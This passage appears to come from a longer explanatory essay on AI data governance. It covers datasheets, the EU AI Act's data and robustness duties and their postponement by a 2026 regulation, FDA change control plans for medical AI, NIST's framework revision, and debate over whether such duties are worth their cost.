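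Some evidence suggests that datasheets help. Boyd (2021), in *Datasheets for Datasets help ML Engineers Notice and Understand Ethical Issues in Training Data*, gave 23 engineers a task with a problematic dataset and asked them to think aloud. Those who had a datasheet mentioned ethical problems earlier and more often than those without one. The study was small and did not test whether the engineers went on to build safer models. Datasheets also leave out any faults that their writers missed.

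### The EU's rules on data

The EU's AI Act makes some of this compulsory for systems it classes as high-risk. These include software for hiring, credit, education and policing, along with AI in some regulated products, such as medical devices.

Article 10 of the EU AI Act requires data for training and testing to be relevant, "sufficiently representative" and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors for the intended purpose (quoted in Davenport, 2025, *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act*). Under the text reproduced in Springlex's *Article 10 Data and data governance*, developers must also look for biases likely to harm health, safety or fundamental rights, especially where a system's outputs influence its later inputs. They must take steps to prevent and reduce the biases they find, and identify gaps in the data. They must also state what their data is supposed to measure, which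 matters when a label is a proxy, such as cost used in place of illness.

Article 15 (in full on the European Commission's *Article 15* page) covers accuracy, robustness and security. Developers must state their system's accuracy in its instructions and, where appropriate, guard against data poisoning. If a system continues to learn after release, they must eliminate the risk of feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs, or reduce it "as far as possible". It is less clear how this applies to a model that stays fixed between yearly retrainings, although the police patrols and the hospital alert show that such a model can also create a feedback loop. Article 10's duty to examine outputs that influence later inputs may fill part of that gap.

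None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for hiring, credit and similar uses. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) moved that date to 2 December 2027 and set 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. National Law Review lists medical devices in the second group, so the later date will apply to many hospital alerts. According to the regulation, technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

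The same regulation made fairness checks easier. Since July 2026, Article 4a has let developers and users of AI systems process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, when strictly necessary to find and correct bias. They may do this only if other data, including synthetic data, would not work, and they must delete the sensitive data afterwards. They may not share it with anyone else, which could complicate the use of trusted third parties. For systems outside the high-risk class, the article permits these checks but does not require them.

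### Planned changes to medical AI in the United States

A manufacturer that significantly changes a medical device in the US normally needs another review by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). This rule works better for a scanner than for a model that needs regular retraining. In December 2022 Congress therefore gave the FDA power to approve predetermined change control plans, and the agency published its final guidance on such plans for AI in December 2024. A plan describes the intended changes, how the manufacturer will make and test them, and their likely benefits and risks. Once the FDA has approved the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application.

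A plan for a sepsis model might allow retraining twice a year on records from the same kinds of hospital. The manufacturer could release a new version only if that version caught at least 80% of cases overall and in each of six patient groups. To use the model on children, the manufacturer would have to apply again.

This approach encourages developers to set their tests before they see the results and reduces the temptation to leave an ageing model unchanged. However, someone has to foresee the change. Al-Horani and Tadesse argue that such plans work well for bounded updates but poorly for the unpredictable drift of real clinics. For example, after a new treatment or a new definition of sepsis is introduced, a manufacturer's approved method could retrain the model on the wrong label.

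### NIST's framework under revision

The US has no general counterpart to the EU's Article 10. The closest equivalent is NIST's voluntary framework, which lists how AI risks differ from those of ordinary software. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity, equity and inclusion, and climate change, according to NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023). NIST had not published a new version by summer 2026. Its *AI Risk Management Framework* page describes version 1.0 as "being revised" and announces separate work, begun in April 2026, on AI in critical infrastructure.

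Version 1.0 of the framework lists fairness "with harmful bias managed" as a characteristic of a trustworthy system. The order does not mention bias by name, so that part may remain. A company that built its fairness checks around the framework can't be sure it will, although the framework is voluntary and never required those checks.

### Are the duties worth having?

The best argument for legal duties is that the people a model harms can seldom see its data, and buyers often can't either. The University of Michigan had the records and staff to check Epic's first sepsis model, and found that it worked poorly there. A small hospital or a rejected job applicant has neither. Vendors acting voluntarily also tend to focus on what customers check, and few customers ask how often a product fails for a group that makes up 5% of their patients.

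Critics can object that "sufficiently representative" does not specify which people the data must represent, or how a developer would prove it when next year's patients will differ from this year's. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) also identifies legal shortcomings in Article 15. Standards are supposed to supply the detail, and their delay is one reason why the duties don't yet apply. Vague duties are also expensive, because a cautious firm documents everything, and the burden is greatest for small firms. The 2026 regulation states that compliance had become a heavier burden than expected, and allows smaller companies a simplified form.

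This objection is weaker against duties that are easier to check, such as counting missed cases by group or keeping monitoring records for longer than 30 days. A company has little room to argue about whether it did these things, though it can argue for years about whether its data is representative. These duties also produce the evidence that would reveal most of the other faults. Whether they reduce harm is still unknown, because the EU's high-risk rules have not yet applied to anyone.

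The revised EU rules also exempt high-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin, until their design changes significantly. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design stays the same. A private lender could therefore keep using a credit model from 2026 indefinitely without meeting Article 10 or 15. The exemption depends on the model's design, but the applicants it assesses will keep changing even if the design does not. A lender might also put off a needed redesign to keep the exemption.
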